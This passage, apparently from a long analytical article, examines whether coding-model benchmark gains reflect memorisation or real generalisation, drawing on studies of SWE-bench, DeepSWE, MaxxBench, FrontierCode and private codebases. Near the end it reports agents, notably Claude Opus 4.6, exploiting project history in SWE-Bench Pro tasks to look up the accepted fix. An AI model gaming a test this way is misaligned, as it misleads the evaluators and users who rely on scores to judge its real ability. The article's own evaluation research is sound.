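If a task's tests are sound, a model passes whether it remembers the fix or works it out. On the `edit_only` task, a model that works out its own good solution will probably fail, because it has no reason to choose that name. Contamination therefore makes the most difference on tasks with faulty tests, which are also the tasks left once models can solve the others.

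A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was just below that, but Vals AI reports higher scores for later models. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so it must have passed at least 25 of the flawed tasks, and Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67.

Some of those passes may be good guesses. Pylint's tests import `get_annotation` alongside a function called `get_visibility`, so a model following the project's naming style could guess the first name from the second. Others may come from knowing later versions of the software, just as a programmer who had used Django 4.1 might know about `edit_only`. The model may also remember some of the fixes, and the scores don't show which of these explanations applies to a given pass.

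### Can outsiders tell what a model remembers?

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to infer what is in it from how the models behave. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models which file needed changing to fix an issue. The models saw the text of the issue and the name of the project, but none of its code. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects, no model scored above 56%.

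This suggests that the models know SWE-bench's projects unusually well, but they may not have seen the answers. Someone who has worked on Django for years could also guess that a bug in the username rules is in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. The other projects' layouts may also be harder to guess.

In a more demanding test, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam removed the functions that the human fix had changed and asked the model to write them, given the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many runs of five consecutive tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) in the model's version also appeared in the human one. They also ran both tests on more recent issues from the same projects, so successive Claude models can be compared. The file-naming figures leave out issues that mention a file path or an import.

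| | Right file, SWE-bench Verified | Right file, newer issues | Text overlap, SWE-bench Verified | Text overlap, newer issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 31% | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 35% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 45% | 27.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 47% | 34.9% | 18.2% |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, file naming improved by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 14 on newer issues. The newer model knows these projects better, but its advantage isn't confined to the benchmark. The text overlap looks more suspicious, because the difference between the two sets of issues grew from 5 points to 11. Even so, overlap rose by about two thirds on the newer issues, so much of the change seems to be a better memory for public code in general. (The newer issues mostly date from after SWE-bench was assembled, but the later models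 may have trained on some of them.)

In a third test, the models saw only the lines just before a fix and had to write what came next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% of tasks, Sonnet 4 in 21% and Opus 4 in 32%. GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 stayed at 17% to 18%, so memory for the benchmark doesn't necessarily grow with each generation. The Claude figures are hard to interpret without newer issues for comparison, because a model that had only become better at predicting code would also match short fixes more often.

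In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 each of nine tasks in five separate sessions and compared the patches. A model that remembers the fix should produce the same patch every time, while one that works it out should vary. The tasks included the three from OpenAI's examples. On the two Django tasks among those three, Opus 4.6 gave identical patches in all five sessions, in about five seconds and without any analysis. One patch matched the human fix line for line, though the model hadn't been shown the code.

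On the Astropy task, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and wrote five different patches, so Song concluded that it didn't remember the fix. Opus 4.5 may have remembered something that Opus 4.6 didn't, or OpenAI's example may never have been good evidence of a remembered fix.

The comparison tasks in Song's test were all hard ones, which fewer than half of the models on public leaderboards solve. This is a weakness because the two Django fixes are tiny, and a capable model might write the same two-line fix every time whether or not it had seen it before. The method needs to be tried on easy tasks that are certain to be new.

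Some methods of detecting memorisation look for statistical traces of it. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a short period of reinforcement learning can hide these traces while leaving the inflated scores in place.

### Models that recite a benchmark

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from base models, which have finished the first stage of training but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. They continue whatever text they receive. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one task from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after they had answered.

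Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash went on to write out the next four HumanEval tasks in order, with their reference solutions. One is a puzzle about counting fruit in which "example" is misspelled as "examble", and the model reproduced the misspelling, which it couldn't have worked out from general knowledge of Python.

Qin and colleagues counted a task as leaked only if a model reproduced its entire description and reference solution, apart from differences in capitalisation and spacing. They then recalculated each score with every leaked task marked wrong. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives each model's score on only the HumanEval tasks it hadn't reproduced.

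| Base model | HumanEval tasks leaked | Original score | Leaked tasks marked wrong | Score on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 98% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six tasks) |

Marking every leaked task wrong assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of them without the leak. This gives ERNIE a score of 3.7% on HumanEval, which can't be a fair estimate of its ability. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python tasks, it still scores 75% with every leaked task marked wrong.

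The correction also penalises some false matches. WinoGrande, a language benchmark, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one can write the other without having memorised it. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of that benchmark. Across the 20 benchmarks in the study, DeepSeek and Hy3 lost 1.5 and 1.3 points on average, and more than a third of that came from WinoGrande. (ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last.)

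The models do about as well on the tasks they didn't recite as on the whole benchmark. But leaving out only the tasks they recited probably corrects too little, because a model may have seen tasks that it can't repeat word for word.

Memory should matter most on questions that a model couldn't otherwise answer, and ERNIE's results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fit that. By the same kind of calculation, it answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% overall, so the leaked questions could account for ERNIE's entire lead. (They may also have been easier.)

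The four base models come from four different companies, so the range from 6.7% to 96.3% shows how much developers differ, not how contamination changes from one generation to the next. The method also requires access to a model's base version, and the developers of Claude and GPT don't normally release theirs.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

One recent pair of models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, does allow a comparison between generations. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If the newer model remembers more of a benchmark's tests, it most likely learned them during that later training.

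The concern began with a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, dated 3 November 2026. They studied Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of the report, in 23.3% of its attempts K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while K3 never did this.

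Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. An automatic judge checked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read. It found them on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. If the two models were equally prone to this, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that it began by listing its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. This method encourages models to make up instructions, so the first result is stronger evidence.

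In one task, the agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges, though the task doesn't give any. Music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so this example isn't conclusive alone. But K3 has the same base and was presumably trained on the same textbooks, so textbook knowledge doesn't easily explain why K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules so much more often.

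Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have made K3.1 Pro better at guessing what a test will check, even though it hadn't seen these particular tests. Schaeffer and Räuker found evidence against this. When they edited a task's instructions to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule. A model that had only guessed the rule should have dropped it after that change.

It is harder to tell how much remembering the rules helped. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks K3.1 Pro first. If the model passed all nine tasks only because it remembered a rule, they would account for 14 points of its score on the 63 tasks. The figure could be lower, since some of those attempts may have failed or would have passed anyway, or higher, since a model can follow a remembered rule without mentioning it.

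### From exposure to a share of the gain

A model that can recite a task has probably trained on it, but it might have solved the task without that memory. To measure how much seeing the answers changes a score, researchers need to train the same model with and without them. Wang and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 38.4% when trained only on other material, and 47.2% when its training also included half of the benchmark questions with worked answers from a stronger model.

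A difference of nearly nine points is larger than the six-month rise that prompted OpenAI's audit, so contamination can raise a score as much as a new generation of models does. But Wang and colleagues trained a small model directly on the answers. A fix that appears a few times among trillions of words of training text would presumably help much less.

Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on Claude or GPT, but the audit limits how much of the gain the flawed tasks could explain. Even if Opus 4.5 failed all 82 flawed tasks and Opus 5 passed them all, the other 418 tasks would still account for 21 of Opus 5's net gain of 103. Opus 5 may have memorised fixes for some of those tasks too. Agents can also raise their scores by looking up fixes during a test.

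## Do the gains survive when familiar tasks are changed?

To see how much a model depends on memory, researchers take a task from a known benchmark and change it so that the remembered answer no longer works. They update the reference solution and tests to match, then compare the model's scores on the two versions. The drop in score is a transfer gap. If a newer model's lead comes from better generalisation, most of that lead should remain on the changed tasks.

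### What researchers can change

The task of adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list could change in at least four ways:

| What changes | Changed version | Does the old solution still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The task describes the list as daily rainfall figures | Yes |
| Parameters | Add up the odd numbers at every third position | No |
| Requirements | Return −1 if there are no such numbers | No, it returns 0 |
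| Starting code | The existing program stores the numbers as text | No, it crashes |

Rewording a task is the gentlest test, because the old solution still passes. A model that recognises the task can answer from memory and show no drop in score. The small models that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained failed on reworded tasks, but a large model may recognise a reworded task more easily.

The other changes make the old solution fail, but replacing a detail gives clearer evidence of memorisation than adding one. A model that fails to return −1 may have memorised the original task, or it may have overlooked a sentence. But if the new task is to add up every third position and the model adds up every second one, carelessness is a poor explanation, because the new description contains no mention of every second position. Schaeffer and Räuker did something similar when they edited Terminal-Bench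 tasks to contradict the hidden tests.

### Families of nearly identical questions

Changing only the parameters has a practical advantage, since a program can generate hundreds of versions of a question along with their tests. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, used this method to build Turbulence, a benchmark of 60 families of Python questions. One family asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, counting both ends. The positions might be 1 and 8 in one question and 100 and 200 in the next. This would be a correct answer to the first:

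```python
def sum_evens(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers[1:9] if n % 2 == 0)
```

A Python slice stops just before the position given after the colon, so the code has a 9, not an 8. The second question needs `numbers[100:201]` but is otherwise the same, so a model that can answer one should be able to answer the other.

An answer counts as correct only if it passes a fixed set of tests and agrees with a reference solution on randomly generated inputs. Honarvar and colleagues collected 1.32 million answers from 22 models, or 500 per family for each model at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. They recorded how many answers were right overall, how many questions a model got right at least once, and how many it got right every time.

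All 22 models had notable weaknesses. They solved some families completely, others not at all, and a large portion only in part. Honarvar and colleagues suggest that gaps in training data or flaws in reasoning might explain this. They find it implausible that a model that can truly reason would answer the question about positions correctly for many values but fail for 100 and 200.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because ordinary slips would also leave families incomplete. A model that gets each question right 98% of the time will rarely answer 100 of them without a mistake. Repeated attempts help separate slips from real gaps. If the 2% of failures were random, the model would get the same question wrong five times in a row only about once in 300 million, so a question it gets wrong every time is good evidence of a gap.

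The temperature results also suggest that the errors are not purely due to chance. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely next word, which should remove most errors caused by an unlucky choice. This setting made some models more consistent but barely changed how many answers were right.

Turbulence provides little evidence about memorised benchmarks, because Honarvar and colleagues wrote its questions from scratch so that they wouldn't resemble anything online. Nor does it tell us much about current models, since the stronger performers included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024 or earlier.

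### MaxxBench

The most direct test for current models is MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026 through the company unLAP. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks written from scratch. Many agents scored much lower on the new versions, even though some of the changes are tiny, such as requiring lowercase filenames.

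The name alludes to "benchmaxxing". As *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines it, this means optimising a model for a benchmark without training on the test tasks themselves, for example by creating similar tasks, tuning the model to the expected answer format or guessing what the grading rewards. Qin and colleagues reproduced the comparison for two models, using the same harness for both versions of the tasks:

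| | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 18% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 19% |

Each model attempted every original task four times and every changed task twice. All the scores are for a single attempt, so this doesn't favour either version, but it makes the scores on the changed tasks less precise. Chance could account for roughly 8 points of each drop, so both drops are real, but the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

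Qin and colleagues suggest that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks, scoring higher on familiar tasks without a matching gain in generalisation. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 8.0 points on the original tasks and by 5.5 on the changed ones, so it kept about two thirds of its lead. The models also come from different companies, so neither figure measures progress from one generation to the next.

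Qin and colleagues reported MaxxBench results for K3.1 Pro but not for the older Kimi K3, so we can't compare how far each model's score fell when the tasks changed. If K3's score had fallen much less, that would have been good evidence that some of K3.1 Pro's gain was specific to the benchmark.

### Were the changed tasks just harder?

A rule about lowercase filenames is trivial by itself, but it adds one more requirement to a large task. *SWE-Touch*, a benchmark of how agents cope when users edit the code, puts the average DeepSWE reference solution at 730 changed lines across seven files. If an agent had to apply the new rule separately in each of seven files, with a 3% chance of missing it each time, it would lose 19% of its passes, the same share as K3.1 Pro, even if it had memorised nothing.

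The simplest control is to have people attempt both versions or judge how hard they are. The study of grade-school arithmetic mentioned earlier checked that people solved its old and new problems at similar rates. For coding, Epoch AI found that developers' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified tasks correlated well with the amount of code changed. But those estimates fell into broad bands, so a new rule about filenames would rarely move a task into a different one. Timing people on both versions would be more sensitive, but expensive for tasks this long. Even then, a change that people barely notice could make a task harder for a model.

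Another control is to make the same kinds of change to unfamiliar tasks. Researchers would write new tasks, prepare a changed version of each and test models on both before publishing either. Since neither version would be familiar, any drop would have to come from added difficulty. If a model's score fell from 70% to 56% on familiar tasks but from 70% to 63% on new ones, added difficulty would explain about half of the drop on familiar tasks.

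An easier check is to test a model released before the benchmark, such as GPT-5.5 for DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE's launch results with 70%, as VentureBeat reported in May 2026, and it is unlikely to have trained on the published tasks because it was already out by then. If MaxxBench's changes only made the tasks harder, GPT-5.5 should lose about the same share of its score as the newer models and end up near 57%. If it stayed close to 70%, familiarity would be the better explanation for the newer models' losses.

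Qin and colleagues used none of these controls in their replication. Turbulence uses a different control, changing only the parameters between questions in the same family. That makes its questions more alike than an original task and its MaxxBench version, but not necessarily equal in difficulty. Suppose the questions in a family were to find the largest, second-largest or third-largest number in a list. Python has a built-in function for finding the largest, but the other two require deciding how to treat ties. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately added unusual parameter values to a few families to cover such special cases, and a model could fail those questions because they are harder.

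Comparing two models on the same pair of benchmarks removes only part of the difficulty problem, since a given increase in difficulty can cost a strong model and a weak one different numbers of points. One common way to allow for this is to compare odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

odds = p / (1 − p)

DeepSeek's odds of success fell 47%, from 3.13 to 1.67. If K3.1 Pro's odds had fallen by the same proportion, it would have scored about 73% on the changed tasks instead of 68%. The extra five-point loss fits the evidence that K3.1 Pro has memorised test rules from another benchmark, but it could also be chance, because the margin of error for its score on the changed tasks alone is about seven points.

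### Edits while the agent is working

*SWE-Touch* (2026) changes the code during a task but leaves the tests unchanged. In one experiment, nine models attempted 25 tasks from DeepSWE and 25 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first recorded each model's uninterrupted attempt at a task. The second time, they inserted three user edits, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the number of commands the model had used in its first attempt.

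The edits lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points on DeepSWE and 4.9 on SWE-bench Pro. With 25 tasks, each is worth four points, so a typical model solved about one fewer task per run. Agents that could only replay a fixed sequence of steps would presumably have done much worse.

These drops are much smaller than the 13 to 16 points in the MaxxBench replication. One possible reason is that the tests didn't change, so a remembered solution could still pass once the agent had dealt with the edits. But the goal also stayed the same, so the agent had no new requirement to meet, which would make the drop smaller even for a model with no memory of the tasks. The experiments also used different models and only partly overlapping tasks, so comparing the drops doesn't show which reason matters more.

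*SWE-Touch* comes close to the control of changing familiar and unfamiliar tasks in the same way. SWE-bench Pro uses changes that real projects made, while the DeepSWE solutions never became part of the projects' public code. A larger drop on SWE-bench Pro would be expected if models relied on familiar fixes, but a difference of 1.5 points means very little with 25 tasks from each benchmark. The nine models include MiniMax M2.5 and its successor, M2.7, but the averages combine all nine, so they don't show whether the newer version copes better with the changes.

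### How much of a real gain could disappear

Comparing K3.1 Pro with an older Kimi model gives a rough limit on how much of the gain is lost when MaxxBench changes the tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored 24% on DeepSWE when the benchmark launched, according to VentureBeat. K3.1 Pro scored 83.8%, about 60 points higher, but only 68.0% on MaxxBench. If K2.6 also scored 24% on MaxxBench, K3.1 Pro would still lead by 44 points, almost three quarters of the original gain. If K2.6 scored lower there, the surviving share would be larger.

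The two DeepSWE scores aren't fully comparable, because K2.6's score covers all 113 tasks, while K3.1 Pro's covers only the 89 that MaxxBench uses. But even if every task K2.6 solved was among those 89, its score on them would be about 30%, and K3.1 Pro would still lead by more than 37 points on the changed tasks. The models also ran in different harnesses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

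So most of the improvement between these two models doesn't depend on remembering exact solutions to DeepSWE tasks, but it could still depend on training for similar tasks. MaxxBench keeps DeepSWE's projects and much of the work in its original tasks, so a model trained on thousands of similar tasks would keep most of its advantage when a filename rule changed.

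## Do the gains carry over to new tasks, private code and unfamiliar languages?

Some tests are even harder than MaxxBench for developers to prepare a model for, because they use problems that appeared after the model's training ended, tasks written from scratch, code that was never public, or programming languages that almost nobody uses.

### Problems newer than the model

LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and records their release dates. Researchers can then test a model using only problems published after its training cutoff, so it can't have memorised them.

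A fair comparison of two model generations has to use problems published after both models' training data end. If the older model's data end in June and the newer model's in December, a September contest is new only to the older model. The newer one could score higher because its training data included the problems. LiveCodeBench's sixth version stops in April 2025, but people still quote it for models released in 2026. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) lists scores on it of 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.9% for Kimi K2.5. Both models probably trained on data from after April 2025, so these scores can't be treated as results on new problems.

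SWE-rebench applies the same idea to GitHub issues, adding fresh tasks over time and running every model in one standard setup. On Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, refreshed in July (Snorkel AI, 2026), Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8, which scored 30.5%, by more than four points at about half the output cost. The benchmark has fewer than a hundred tasks, so that lead could be luck. Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, but all three solved only 13 of the same tasks, so models with equal scores can differ greatly in what they can do.

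The largest gain on recent material is in security work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI worried that models had seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second set using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the recent set, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 39.0%. On the original benchmark, they scored 78.5% and 100%.

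Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% doesn't prove memorisation, because the two scores may count different things. The recent score counts only cases where the model could run any code it liked on the target, and the original may give credit for less. The comparison between Sol and Astra on the recent set doesn't have that problem. Astra came out in September, so its later training could have overlapped with the earliest of these vulnerabilities, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise. Writing exploits is a narrow skill, though, and OpenAI may have trained Astra more heavily for it.

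### DeepSWE: tasks written from scratch

Even a new GitHub issue can resemble thousands of old ones, and its fix becomes public once the project accepts it. Solutions to the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, are never merged into the projects. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects, in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Every model on the public leaderboard attempts each task four times, with the same harness and no internet access.

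*DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Datacurve, the company that makes the benchmark, explains that engineers write the tasks for projects they know well, often as maintainers. The prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions have about five times as many lines. The tests check what the code does, not what its functions are called, which should avoid faults like the one in SWE-bench Verified's `get_annotation` test.

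These are scores for older and newer models from four companies:

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24% | Kimi K3 | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% |

The older scores come from VentureBeat's launch report and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The newer ones come from OpenAI and from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, an index of published results. The newer models ran on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has the same tasks but grades the code in a separate environment and removes later changes from each project's history. Both differences make cheating harder, so they probably don't inflate the newer scores.

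DeepSWE's launch scores, from models that predate its published tasks, show a difference that an older benchmark missed. According to Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, the developers of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 both reported 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 led by 46 points. K2.6 may have fallen behind without having memorised anything, because each developer used its own harness for SWE-Bench Pro, and DeepSWE has longer tasks and vaguer prompts. Even so, the SWE-Bench Pro scores would have badly misled anyone choosing a model for this kind of work.

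The newer scores are harder to interpret because Datacurve has published the tasks with their reference solutions, and all four newer models came out after the benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 44 points higher than K2.6, almost matching GPT-5.5. That gain could come from real improvement, training on similar tasks, or both, and it's impossible to tell which from DeepSWE alone.

Many of the remaining failures are omissions. Shi reports that Claude models left out part of a request in roughly two thirds of the attempts his team examined, while GPT models were the least likely to miss a requirement. For example, an agent asked to support both synchronous and asynchronous calls to a function might build only the synchronous version. Such an omission is hardly a failure to generalise, since an agent that can write the synchronous version can usually write the asynchronous one too.

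### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Successive versions of a benchmark offer another way to test whether gains carry over. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for eight models on both the new version and its predecessor. Open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Each answer is scored on a weighted list of criteria, but gets zero if it fails any blocking criterion.

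| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

SWE-2 was less than five points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1, but almost 22 points behind on version 2.0. This raises the suspicion that developers had tuned some models for the older version.

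Version 2.0 is also harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, which lowers every model's score. As a rough estimate, if a model meets each criterion with the same independent probability, having 43% more of them turns a pass rate of p into p^1.43. Opus 5.5 would then fall from 54.6% to 42% and SWE-2 from 50.0% to 37%, still five points apart. Opus 5.5 actually scored slightly above its estimate, and SWE-2 scored far below its own. FrontierCode scores aren't simple pass rates, so these estimates are only a guide, but more criteria of the same kind can't explain the wider gap.

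The two remaining explanations are tuning for version 1.1 and a difference in what the two versions test. Cognition says version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug in one part of the code also exists in a similar part the prompt doesn't mention. A model could be weak at this without having trained on the older tasks. Under either explanation, a close result on version 1.1 doesn't show that two models are equally good.

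Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which models look good and in showing that coding is "far from solved". SWE-2 seems to be Cognition's own model, judging by the name (it released SWE-1.5 in 2025). If so, Cognition published a result in which its model's score fell by more than half, which makes deliberate bias in that model's favour less likely.

The same benchmark also allows one of the better comparisons between generations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Fable 5.2 came out only two weeks after the benchmark, so there was little time to train on it. On DeepSWE, which had been public since May, the gain was only about 7 points. If the gains came from training on the benchmarks, they should be larger on the older one, but the reverse happened. The model may still have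 memorised some relevant code, since many of the new tasks started as real changes to public projects. But in 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted.

### Code that was never public

The SWE-Bench Pro benchmark includes a private set of tasks because companies can't train models on code they can't access. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes this set as 276 tasks from 18 codebases belonging to startups. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects, which were chosen because their licences discourage companies from training on them. Another 858 tasks are held in reserve.

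The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of that rise did not come from better models. The same model, GPT-5, scored about 23% at launch and 41.8% on Scale's later leaderboard. Scale had limited some early runs to 50 steps and later allowed 250. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one, the prompt specifies a single space before a symbol, but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

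The private set gives a better view of the models themselves. These are Scale's results for four pairs, with the private scores taken from Morph's copy of the leaderboard:

| | Public set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 32.2% |
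| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |

Every newer model did better on the private code. The Claude pair looks the most impressive, because the private score doubled and the transfer gap shrank from 22.5 points to 4.8. But Scale tested the two Claude models with different harnesses, as it did with the GPT pair, so part of the improvement may come from the software around the model.

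On the private set, both Gemini models ran in the older harness and both Muse models in the newer one. Gemini's gain of 14 points is well outside the margin of error and is among the clearest signs of progress on code that no model could have memorised. Muse Spark gained 6.8 points on private code and 6.5 on public code. Each private score has a margin of about six points, so this comparison shows only that the gain was not clearly smaller on private code.

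In the launch results, GPT-5 scored about 23% on public code and 14.9% on private code, a drop of about 8 points. Morph describes larger drops, such as GPT-5's from 41.8% to 14.9%, but that comparison is misleading because it uses a later public score with the launch private score.

Keeping code private prevents a model from memorising a fix, but not from finding one during the test. A user of the newer harness reported in March 2026 that SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with the project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug, and that Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. Shi found attempts to exploit it in 25% of runs by Opus 4.6, 18% by Opus 4.7, about 1% by Gemini models and none by GPT models. If the private tasks also came with their history, Opus 4.6's 47.1% score may include some fixes it looked up.

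The newest models don't appear on Scale's private leaderboard, but Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests them on code licensed from companies. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a quote from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. The agent has to work out these rules from the code and the connected services.

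Real-SWE tests models on private business code, but has only ten tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16.2% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 33.8%, both in OpenAI's own harness. Each model attempted each task eight times, so the scores correspond to 13 and 27 successes out of 80. Two tasks that Sol always failed and Astra always passed would be more than enough to produce the difference. Eight attempts per task make each model's result fairly reliable for these ten tasks, but not for private code in general.

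### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Even private codebases use familiar languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) instead tests whether models can solve 80 short problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Python has at least 340 times as many public projects on GitHub as any of the five, and companies have little reason to train models on these languages.

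Brainfuck, the best known, has eight commands, each a single symbol. They move along a row of memory cells and change the current cell by one. This is how to add one cell to the next:

```
[->+<]
```

It means "until this cell is zero, subtract one, step right, add one and step back". Printing an ordinary number takes far more symbols, and the programmer has to keep track of what each cell holds.

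The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in the esoteric languages, even with the language's documentation and five rounds of feedback from running the code. With that help, GPT-5.4 solved one more problem in each of four languages than o4-mini, which was released about a year earlier. Neither solved any in Whitespace. On this evidence, OpenAI's models barely improved at writing code in unfamiliar languages over that year.

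Some models did much better with tools. Sharma and colleagues later tested six agents on four of the languages, letting them edit files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Whitespace, where every model had scored zero earlier, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem.

The strongest agents had mostly stopped writing Brainfuck themselves. They wrote Python programs that produced it. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters by hand, and it failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a program of 24,500 characters that passed. Results for GPT-5.4 on the 80 Brainfuck problems suggest how much each kind of help was worth:

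| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Agent tools, but no generators | 29 |
| Agent tools, generators allowed | 79 |

The first two rows come from the earlier study, which also differed in other ways, but the last two come from a direct comparison. A generator can name each memory cell and reuse working code, so the agent doesn't have to track every position by hand. Much of the generator's advantage therefore comes from preventing slips. Finding that approach without a hint is still a good example of generalisation, because the agent turned an unfamiliar problem into one it already knew how to solve.

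Weaker agents needed more than the idea of using a generator. Sharma and colleagues gave them written advice to use one, but Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same number as without it. When they also gave the agents a small library of working Python helpers, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

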